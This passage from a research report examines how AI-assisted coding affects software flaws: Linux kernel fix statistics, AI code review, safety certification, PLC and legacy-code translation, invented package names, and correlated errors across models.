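Beale compared the number of fixes to code in 2026 with the number for code of the same age in earlier years. From July to September, code more than six months old received 3.9 times the normal number of fixes. Part of the increase is due to developers using the Fixes tag more consistently. Beale estimates that the increase is about threefold after allowing for this and comparing only with the most recent year.

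The rise must come mainly from people finding more flaws in old code, since code written years ago can't have become worse in 2026. The increase was greatest, roughly four to six times, for code five to ten years old, nearly all of which people wrote before the first widely used coding assistants. It was also larger in the kernel's core (4.5 times) than in drivers (3.4 times), although the core had already received the most review and automated testing.

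The people making the fixes changed too. This table covers fixes to code more than six months old:

| Author of the fix | Fixes, October–December 2025 | Fixes, July–September 2026 | Share declaring AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established (five or more fixes in the previous two years) | 1,500 | 2,888 | 27% |
| Occasional | 637 | 2,146 | 28% |
| First-time | 258 | 3,149 | 34% |
| All | 2,395 | 8,183 | 30% |

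First-time contributors made twelve times as many fixes as before. Contributors declared AI use in six fixes in the last quarter of 2025 and in 2,457 in the third quarter of 2026, a rise equal to 42% of the increase in fixes. Even without the declared fixes, old code received about twice the normal number. AI probably also contributed to many undeclared fixes, where the contributor left out the tag or AI found the bug and a person wrote the patch. Of the 30 people and systems credited most often with reporting bugs between April and September, 25 had no credited report in the previous year. Beale calls all this strong circumstantial evidence, but not proof, that AI caused the surge.

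The tag may mean that AI found the bug, traced its origin, wrote the patch or reviewed it, so the 30% is not the share of fixes that AI wrote.

Review and testing have not quite kept up with the number of patches. Between April–September 2025 and the same months of 2026, fixes to old code tripled from 4,498 to 13,562. The share with a recorded review fell only from 54% to 49%, because there were 50% more reviewers and each did about 70% more reviews. The share with a recorded test fell from 11.8% to 6.9%. Maintainers sometimes review or test a patch without adding a tag, so the true shares are probably higher. The fall in testing is a particular concern for drivers, because a patch can look right and still fail on the actual device. Kroah-Hartman's rule for staging requires testing on the device.

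### How long flaws stay hidden

Between 2022 and 2025, the median kernel vulnerability was a little over three years old when fixed, and about 16% of vulnerabilities were more than ten years old. In 2026 the median rose to 4.9 years and the share over ten years to 25%. The increase came about because people were finding old flaws that earlier searches had missed, not because flaws had become harder to find.

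Beale also counted how often a fix itself later needed fixing, which shows how quickly problems emerge in a small piece of new code. These are the totals at the pace of discovery before 2026:

| Time since the fix | Later repairs per 1,000 fixes |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 24 |
| 6 months | 52 |
| 1 year | 64 |
| 2 years | 76 |
| 3 years | 84 |
| 5 years | about 90 |
| 10 years | about 100 |

About half of the repairs in the first ten years come within six months, and about a tenth come after five years. Roughly the same number of repairs come each time the code's age doubles, with 12 between the first and second years and about 10 between the fifth and tenth. Developers therefore can't assume that code is free of flaws just because it has run for several years.

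Vulnerabilities tend to surface later than this table suggests, probably because ordinary bugs are more likely to cause trouble in normal use. If vulnerabilities written in 2026 stayed hidden as long as those fixed between 2022 and 2025, about half of the ones that developers eventually fix would still be in the kernel in 2029, and about one in six would still be there in 2036.

AI searches should shorten these times, since flaws in old code are now being found about three times as fast. However, Beale found no such increase for recent code. Fixes between one and six months old needed repair about as often as before, and fixes less than a month old needed it about half as often.

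The recent fixes may be better, or easier to get right. Or they may contain just as many mistakes that nobody has noticed because attention has moved to older code. In that case, the missing repairs should appear within one to two years. Fixes made in June and July 2026 will be six months old in December and January, which will give the first hint of which explanation is right.

All these times end when the fix enters mainline, but phones and routers stay vulnerable until they get the update.

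### Sashiko, the AI reviewer

Google developed Sashiko and has donated it to the Linux Foundation. The system checks new kernel patches for errors in logic, memory use and locking (which stops two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once), then sends comments to the mailing list. Kicinski wrote in August that kernel reviewers run several leading models on each patch to weed out problems that a model has invented, according to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

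Sashiko's developers tested it on 1,000 past commits that people later had to fix. According to an essay on bubbles.town, the published result was that Sashiko caught 53.6% of the bugs. The test included only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so it doesn't show that Sashiko is better than people. It does suggest that Sashiko could stop about half of the flaws that reviewers now miss, if developers acted on every correct comment. The models' training data may also have included some of the later fixes, which would make the result too high.

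Developers reply to only 21.2% of Sashiko's emails, according to figures cited by Wu and colleagues. If developers corrected patches only when they replied, and were no more likely to reply to correct comments than to incorrect ones, Sashiko would stop about 11% of these flaws instead of 54%. The real figure is probably higher than 11%, since a developer can correct a patch without replying.

One reason for the silence is false alarms. An evaluation of 48 review threads found that Sashiko was wrong in 16 of them. A maintainer who receives a plausible warning may need hours to find out whether it is true. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a patch moved one operation out of a loop. In simplified form, the change looked like this:

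```c
/* before the patch */
for (i = 0; i < count; i++)
    use(p->ctx->root, i);

/* after the patch */
root = p->ctx->root;
for (i = 0; i < count; i++)
    use(root, i);
```

The new version can crash when `count` is zero, although it looks like a harmless cleanup. The old code never touches `p` in that case, but the new code follows the pointer even if it doesn't lead to valid memory. The developer accepted that the patch was faulty after seeing a small program that triggered the bug.

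Wu and colleagues built a system that tries to write such programs automatically. Given 100 recent Sashiko reviews, it produced a working program for 49, and maintainers confirmed 34 of those bugs (69.4%). They had confirmed only 9.3% of Sashiko's reports when given text alone. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the benefit of a working program, because the system is more likely to succeed when the bug is real. But the 34 confirmed bugs show that at least a third of the 100 reviews were correct, so the 9.3% rate reflects maintainers' lack of time more than Sashiko's accuracy.

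AI is also starting to supply more of the fixes. In November, Torvalds said the kernel's packet-filter code, BPF, had received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

### Whether AI adds or removes kernel flaws

For small fixes, AI almost certainly removes more flaws than it adds. Fixes made between 2018 and 2023 needed about 76 further repairs per 1,000 within two years. Even if fixes made with AI needed three times as many, 1,000 of them would leave roughly 230 problems behind and remove far more. Kroah-Hartman's one-third error rate is higher, but it applies to patches that no maintainer had yet reviewed.

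New features and drivers are riskier. The median CVE fix changes 7 lines, while the median commit that introduced one of these vulnerabilities changed 156.

A rough calculation suggests that AI has also reduced the total number of flaws in the kernel so far. From July to September 2026, developers made about 5,900 more fixes to old code than in an average quarter of the previous year. Around 90,000 changes enter the kernel each year, and at the rates of 2021 to 2025, one quarter's changes would need about 2,500 repairs within two years. New code would have to contain more than three times as many flaws as before to cancel out the extra fixes.

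There is no sign of that yet. From April to September 2026, ordinary changes made since October 2025 received 1.2 times the normal number of fixes for their age, and more consistent tagging could explain most of the difference. But this code is very young, and much of the search for flaws targets older code. The calculation also leaves out flaws that take more than two years to surface and treats all flaws as equally serious. The balance could also change later, because the supply of old flaws is limited and people and models will keep adding new ones.

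The best available test would use the tags that remain. If a fix's Fixes tag names a commit marked "Assisted-by", AI may have introduced the bug, and researchers could read both patches to see what went wrong. They could also compare how often tagged and untagged commits need repair, matching them by size, subsystem and the author's experience. At past rates, the 1,884 tagged changes in the 7.3 cycle would need about 200 repairs within two years, enough to detect a difference of about a quarter in the repair rate. Beale does not report this comparison.

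Undeclared AI use would make any difference in flaw rates between tagged and untagged changes look smaller. Suppose AI-assisted changes have twice as many flaws as human ones, and AI also helped with half of the untagged changes. The untagged group would then have 1.5 times the human rate, so the tagged group's rate would be only a third higher. Researchers could correct for this by surveying a random sample of patch authors to estimate undeclared use. The survey should be confidential, since fear of a backlash was one reason people left out the tag.

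## Aircraft, industrial controllers and old mainframe code

Unlike kernel maintainers, who decide for themselves how closely to check a patch, companies that make flight software or emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants usually have to show a regulator or an outside assessor how they checked the code. The main rulebooks are DO-178C for aircraft and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment. Their current editions are older than any coding assistant, and their requirements are the same whoever wrote the code.

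### What the two standards require

DO-178C classifies software by the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A (loss of the aircraft) to Level E (no effect on safety). Developers write requirements and trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the top levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the project also has to define and follow a coding standard.

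Developers must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, may open only if `on_ground and (wheels_turning or override)` is true.

| Test | on_ground | wheels_turning | override | Reversers may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
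| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Level C only requires the tests to run every statement, and test 1 would do that. Level B also requires each decision to come out both ways, so it needs test 2. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes all four tests. For example, tests 3 and 4 differ only in the override.

Measuring the coverage of tests written from the requirements would catch some of the mistakes that models make. If a model adds a feature nobody asked for, no test runs it and the coverage report shows a gap. But coverage can't reveal missing code. The copy function in the invented pump controller, which lacked a length check, would reach full coverage with a 40-byte message. A 300-byte test would expose the flaw, but only if someone had written a requirement about long messages.

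IEC 61508 covers safety functions such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It gives each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with a target failure rate. For a system that works continuously, the strictest target in the draft third edition of the standard's software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Such targets suit parts that wear out. A software flaw is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, and according to the draft, the likelihood of such failures generally can't be quantified. The standard therefore relies on a careful development process. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, counts over 200 requirements meant to give software 16 properties, including predictability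 and freedom from faults. The post asks whether AI-generated software can still provide evidence of these properties, and leaves the question open.

### AI as a development tool

Certification treats a program that helps to produce or check software as a tool. Developers who rely on a tool's output without checking it may first have to qualify the tool by showing that it can be trusted for that job. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), applied this idea to AI in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. It said that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification, but that tools whose outputs people rely on unchecked in safety-related work should be qualified. The paper doesn't mention coding tools specifically. By its logic, a model could draft flight software if the usual checks followed, but could not also replace those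 checks.

Qualifying a language model would be hard. In the talk *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the embedded-software company Wind River, argued that probabilistic output is a poor fit for a process built on predictability, and that a person must stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

Most of the aviation industry's new rules on AI concern AI that runs on the aircraft rather than AI-generated code. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a forthcoming standard for equipment that contains machine learning. The target date was June 2026, but by that month ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) gave the end of the year. EASA's proposed rules leave generative AI to a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace.

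The draft of IEC 61508-3 leaves AI to outside guidance. The BSI text of its scope names the ISO/IEC 22440 series as one source, and ELISA's slides mention a draft appendix in that series on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Companies rarely publish their certification evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much certified code a model has already drafted.

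### Code for industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that runs machinery such as pumps and conveyor belts. It repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs, in a cycle called a scan. Engineers often write the program in Structured Text, a language somewhat like Pascal. Since 2024, Siemens has sold an assistant that generates such code, but the best recent measurements are of general-purpose models.

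Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 tasks, mostly based on public code. They ran each generated program beside a reference program in simulation and compared every output after every scan. One task was a shift register, which moves a row of four bits along by one place and puts a new bit at the front. In simplified form, the reference program and GPT-4o's version were:

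```
(* reference *)
Q3 := Q2;  Q2 := Q1;  Q1 := Q0;  Q0 := D0;

(* GPT-4o *)
Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;
```

If the bits are 1111 and the new bit is 0, the reference program gives 0111. GPT-4o's version overwrites Q0 first and then copies the new value into the other three bits, giving 0000. In the test, a reset two scans later set both programs to the same state, so a check of the final outputs found nothing wrong. If each bit had been holding a valve open, all four valves would have closed instead of one.

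Chen and colleagues also adapted three published systems that add extra steps around a model, and built their own, CycleGen. It writes five versions of a program and picks the one that does best on tests the model wrote beforehand.

| Method (average of eight models) | Compiles | Correct at every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Single request to the model | 84.9% | 74.6% |
| LLM4PLC | 90.5% | 74.4% |
| Agents4PLC | 88.2% | 76.3% |
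| AutoPLC | 72.3% | 62.9% |
| CycleGen | 94.9% | 83.3% |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, LLM4PLC's compiler feedback increased the number of programs that compiled but not the number that worked. The tests were a little unfair to LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, which normally use formal verification too. The team had to omit that step because the published versions lacked a suitable set of properties to verify.

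Models did much worse on longer programs. With a single request, they got 87% of tasks right when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, and 49% when it had more than 80. Newer models would probably do better, since several of the eight tested were already well behind the best available at the time.

Weak checks let many of these errors through. Of 157 programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, checking only the last scan of each scenario missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. In a run with GPT-4o, the verification gate in SemaPLC, a fourth published system, accepted 75 programs, of which 6 were wrong, and rejected 42 that were right.

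### The uncertified code around a safety function

Plants usually keep safety functions separate from ordinary control. One controller might run a pump while another does nothing but stop it if the pressure gets too high. Only the safety controller's program has to meet IEC 61508. The ordinary controller's program, the scripts that move data, the operators' screens and the spreadsheets of settings may all get much less checking.

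A model's mistakes are therefore more likely to enter through the uncertified code. If a plant had 100 times as much uncertified code as certified code, and flaws in the uncertified code were 10 times as likely to escape review and testing, the uncertified code would have 1,000 times as many released flaws, assuming both were programmed equally well. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones.

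Most of those flaws can't defeat a separate safety function. If an AI-written script sets the pump to run too fast, the safety controller should still stop it. Flaws are more dangerous in ordinary software that can change the safety function itself. For example, an engineer might ask a model for a script that loads pressure limits from a spreadsheet into a safety controller that reads them in bar. If the spreadsheet gives a limit of 145 psi, which is about 10 bar, and the script copies the number without converting it, the certified program will run as designed but won't stop the pump until the pressure reaches 145 bar.

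IEC's draft has annexes on configuration data and on support tools, so an assessor should ask about a script like that. But someone first has to recognise that the script is a tool that matters, and this is easy to miss when it takes two minutes to generate. Attackers can use the same route. In the 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which didn't involve AI, intruders reached the safety controllers through an engineering workstation.

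### Translating COBOL and C

Banks and government agencies still run a lot of COBOL, a business language from 1959 that fewer and fewer programmers know. AI could translate the code into Java. The old code may be the only written record of the rules it follows, so the translation has to keep them all, including the odd ones.

Rounding behavior is easy to lose when translating COBOL to Java. A 2% fee on 19.99 is 0.3998. A COBOL field with two decimal places normally drops the extra digits and stores 0.39, while a Java version that rounds to the nearest cent stores 0.40. A test with 20.00 would miss the difference because both programs give 0.40. Over ten million payments of 19.99, the total fees would differ by 100,000.

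*COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports on a model trained specially for COBOL. Its larger version produced Java that compiled in 97.9% of cases and passed the tests in 83.9%, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled failed them. These figures come from benchmark tasks, and banks rarely publish comparable ones from their own migrations.

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) calls it impractical to prove that the old and new programs always behave the same way, though such a proof would be ideal. No method can determine this for all programs, and existing tools can't handle the differences between COBOL and Java. Expert review is too slow at this scale, and AI judges often lack information about the IBM software that COBOL programs depend on.

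Translation from C to Rust has a different purpose, which is to prevent most memory errors, including the kind caused by the missing length check in the pump example. The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme called TRACTOR to automate this translation. *ORBIT* (2026) describes one of the programme's test sets, with 150 C programs and six competing teams. According to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026), full automation is still an aspiration and human judgement remains essential. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wrote of a goal to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030 with the help of AI. He then clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows this way.

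The usual way to test a translated program is to run it and the original on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) did this for eleven AI translators whose developers had published both the C code and the Rust translations. Hassnain excluded inputs for which C doesn't define a result, since no translation can be wrong there.

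| Translator | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective ones that passed the developers' own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| Other five | 18 | 8 | 5 |

About 13% of the translations had a defect. The true share is probably higher, because Hassnain also planted bugs and the tests caught only 20% to 91% of them, depending on the translator. But many of the defects appear only on unusual inputs. About half of those in ACTOR's translations involve reading numbers. For example, C accepts a 12 with a space in front of it, but Rust rejects it. Others are plain mistakes, such as a translation of the standard `tail` program that prints the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes.

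One of FLOURINE's defects shows how a small difference between languages can ruin a result. The C function packs four bytes into one large number by shifting the second byte 8 places to the left, the third 16 and the fourth 24. The Rust handled the second byte like this:

```rust
let o2 = o2.wrapping_shl(8) as u32;   // as translated
let o2 = (o2 as u32) << 8;            // correct
```

The translated line shifts the value while it is still only 8 bits wide. At that width, this Rust operation treats a shift of 8 as a shift of 0, so the byte doesn't move. The other two shifts also have no effect, so the function just adds the four bytes. For 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returns 337 instead of 775,475,992. A test in which the last three bytes are zero would still pass.

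FLOURINE's check had caught this error, but its developers published the rejected version, apparently by mistake, along with 19 other files that the check had rejected. With the other translators, the check itself was usually too weak. Of the 86 defective translations that passed, 81 did so because the published check never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the problem. Hassnain surveyed 34 translators and found only one, Heimdall, whose developers had tested their check on translations they knew to be wrong.

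### Proofs and wrong specifications

Formal verification can cover every possible input. A person states what the code must do in a precise language, and a program checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. This has taken a great deal of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of C.

AI can do some of the verification work. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which models use a requirement in English and the matching C code to write assertions, which are statements that must hold when the code runs. A checker called ESBMC then tests the assertions. The examples included flight software. The method could extend to industrial controllers, since *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes earlier work that compiled 40 real controller programs to C and verified the result.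 A model can also write the proof. A mistake in the proof wastes time but does little harm, because the checker rejects a proof that doesn't work.

A mistake in the specification is more dangerous. Aircraft often have three sensors for the same quantity, so that one can fail safely. Suppose the specification for the code that combines their readings requires only that the output lie between the lowest and the highest. Code that always returns the lowest reading meets this requirement, and a checker will prove that it does. If two sensors read 250 knots and a broken one reads 0, the output is 0. The specification should have required the middle reading.

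If one model writes both the specification and the code, it may misread the requirement in the same way twice. Chen and colleagues warn of this for CycleGen, whose tests and programs come from the same model. Charrier also mentions using AI to write requirements for existing code by working out what the code is for. This could help with undocumented old systems, but requirements based on what the code already does may include its flaws. For example, if the code never checks a message's length, the new requirements may omit that check too.

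The setup of a proof can also be wrong. According to VERT's records, 90 translations passed a formal checker, but Hassnain found that the checker never reached the line that compares each original program with its translation. One of the Rust translations computes n² instead of n(2n − 1), so for n = 3 it returns 9 rather than 15. The checker was set up to try the original only at n = 0 and n = 1, where the two formulas agree, so it would have missed the error even if the comparison had run.

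Certification has the same limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) repeats a claim that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Whether that is true depends on whether a faulty design counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software worked as designed, but the design let it push the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

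### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software products with a digital connection, makes manufacturers responsible for their products' security. The text on EUR-Lex defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes such a product, or has it made, and sells it under their own name. The definition has no exception for code from a model, so a company can't pass the duty to its AI supplier. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Most of the other duties, including secure design, start on 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience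 Act*, 2026). A pump controller that goes on sale before then is generally exempt from those later duties unless the maker substantially modifies it (Addleshaw Goddard, *CRA reporting obligations*), but the reporting rules apply regardless of its age.

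## The same weakness in unrelated programs

If a model tends to make a particular mistake, it can make it in software for both a bank in Madrid and a hospital in Ohio, even though the two programs share no code and no maintainer. A shared flaw is a weakness that one model, or several similar models, wrote into unrelated programs. Unlike Log4Shell, a shared flaw can't be traced through dependency lists, and whoever fixes one program has no reason to contact the owner of the other.

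A popular model makes much the same mistakes in every project that uses it. Human programmers also repeat each other's mistakes, but their habits vary from person to person.

### Packages that don't exist

The best-measured example is package names that models invent. Anyone can publish packages to the main public registries for Python (PyPI) and JavaScript (npm). Trying to install a package under an unregistered name fails harmlessly, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and can run the attacker's code immediately.

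In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About half the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of those didn't exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, which anyone can download and run.

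An attacker needs invented package names that a model will repeat. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore ask a model common programming questions, note the package names it invents and register those that are free. Later users with similar questions will get the same names. Checking that a package exists won't protect them, because the attacker will already have registered it.

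In April 2026, Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* tested five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with the same prompts. Of the packages they mentioned, 3.6% to 5.0% were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. That is close to the commercial rate of 2024, though the comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones, but smaller open models can still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small, and found that they invented about 25% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, cut this to 11.5%.

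Most invented package names are specific to one model (81% of the distinct names in the 2024 test). But the five models in Churilov's test all invented the same 104 names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, yet they accounted for 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models.

Churilov suggests that the models pick up such names from the same tutorials and documentation, which often refer to a package by an informal name. About half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character.

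### Who has registered the names

Attackers have used this method, but there is little sign that they have done so on a large scale. When Churilov checked the registries in November 2026, 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered in the previous six months or so. One of those packages contained malware, and npm had removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to stop attackers from taking the names.

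At least 23 more names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Attackers may have chosen some of these for another reason, such as similarity to a popular package, but a model that suggests them still sends people to a dangerous address.

Churilov's list of names that all five models invent was accidentally public for six months. About 1% of the names on it were registered in that time, the same share as for unpublished names. The groups were small, so the comparison would probably have missed any increase smaller than tenfold.

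In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the npm name `react-codeshift` before an attacker could. A model had apparently blended two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. According to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution*, nobody had reviewed the files, other projects copied them, and agents tried to install the package every day.

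Xygeni, which also sells security products, reports that models sometimes shorten the name of a real package, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, to `unused-imports`, and that someone had published malware under the shorter name. People and agents kept installing it even after npm put it under a security hold, which replaces a package with a placeholder. Those later installations should have been harmless, but they show that the shorter name was still in use.

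### The same type of weakness or the same flaw

Invented package names are an extreme case, because one registration attacks everyone who installs the package. Most similarities between models' mistakes are looser.

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three Python scripts. One collects prices from web pages, one emails a list of people and one sorts files into folders. Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts and found 17 classes of vulnerability. Nine classes appeared in code from all three platforms, and 14 in code from at least two.

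The evidence is suggestive, but the study is small. Each platform wrote each script only once, and nobody checked the findings by hand. Claude Code could report at most five problems per script and reported exactly five every time, so the similar totals are weak evidence of whether one platform's code is safer. Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so some overlap with ChatGPT is unsurprising.

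Two programs with the same class of vulnerability may still need quite different attacks. These examples show how much an attacker could reuse:

| What the programs share | Example | What the attacker can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| A class of weakness | Both build file paths from unchecked input | The general idea |
| Nearly identical faulty code | Both check web addresses with the same faulty pattern | Most of the attack, with small changes |
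| An identical detail | Both install the same invented package, or protect logins with the same example key | The whole attack |

Kahn and Hastings' result belongs in the first row. Wang and colleagues warn of near-identical insecure templates, which would belong in the second row, but they do not measure them. Good evidence for the third row is mostly limited to package names.

### What changes when flaws are linked

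Suppose that each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of containing a certain flaw. The expected number of flawed systems is *np*, whether or not the flaws are linked. The chance that every system is flawed is *p*ⁿ if the flaws are independent, but it rises to *p* if all the systems get the relevant code from one source, so that either all of them have the flaw or none do.

This table covers five systems, each with a 10% chance of a flaw. In the middle row, there is a 20% chance that all five rely on one source, and otherwise they are independent.

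| Link between the flaws | Expected number of flawed systems | Chance that none is flawed | Chance that all five are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 59% | 0.001% |
| Partial | 0.5 | 65% | 2% |
| Complete | 0.5 | 90% | 10% |

A complete link makes it 10,000 times as likely that all five systems are flawed, and also more likely that none is. It doesn't change the odds that any one system is flawed, but it matters to anyone who relies on the systems not failing together, such as a hospital whose backup records system is supposed to work when the main one doesn't.

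With many systems, even a weak link has a large effect. If *ρ* is the correlation between the flaws in any two systems, the variance of the number of flawed systems is:

variance = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If 10,000 systems each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the expected number of flawed systems is 100. If the flaws are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two systems raises the standard deviation to about 100. The average stays the same, but several hundred flawed systems becomes a realistic outcome. If the correlation is 1, either all 10,000 systems are flawed or none are.

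### Programs written separately

Engineers relied on independence between programs long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every program passed 200 tests, then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. The paper's test statistic implies that this would have happened about 126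 times if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the cosine comparison wrong in close cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places without copying each other.

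Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents that used 23 different models. The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests had 429 joint failures in a million inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected. The ratio for the students' programs was about ten. But each input is counted only once, whether two programs fail on it or a dozen do. In 121 of the 210 pairs of agents' programs in which both failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs, often even though they were written in different programming languages by different agents.

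The most common cause was a mistake in geometry. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. When at least two programs in a group had the same mistake, voting did not help on the inputs that triggered it.

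Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that failures also overlapped in twelve models' answers to 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs produced less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program has to accept, and an attacker would try these inputs too.

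Models also make similar mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

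Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models in their programming study had the most distinctive failures. This is the reverse of the multiple-choice result, in which better models made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. The difference may come from the tasks. A multiple-choice question allows only a few wrong answers, and if the official answer is wrong, models that answer correctly will all be marked as making the same error. The programming result is more relevant here, but many of the models in that study were small or old, so it may not hold for the best models now.

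Some kinds of error do vary between models. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 errors from seven models and reports substantial differences between the models' error patterns. But it covers only errors that stop a program from compiling or make it crash, and programmers are likely to notice many of those before release.

### A second model as reviewer

The same arithmetic applies when one model reviews another's code. The share of flaws that two reviewers both miss is:

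share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two reviewers check code with 1,000 flaws and each misses 20% of them, close to the 21% that models missed in their own code in *Broken by Default*. If the second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first's, 40 flaws remain. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 120 remain. If both miss the same flaws, 200 remain, as many as after one review.

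*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are close to that last case. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which favours replacing human reviewers with AI, acknowledges that a model may miss the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. Its main remedy for missed flaws is several reviewers, possibly based on different models.

There is some evidence that having a different model review the work helps catch errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have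 come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A smaller model from Google did no better than the original model. Some of the data are also uncertain because the records of the same-model reviews omit the model's raw output.

A weaker reviewer can make code worse if it is allowed to change it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 contest problems. They then asked each model to correct its own programs and the other's without running them.

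| Writer | Correct without review | Correct after Claude's review | Correct after GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
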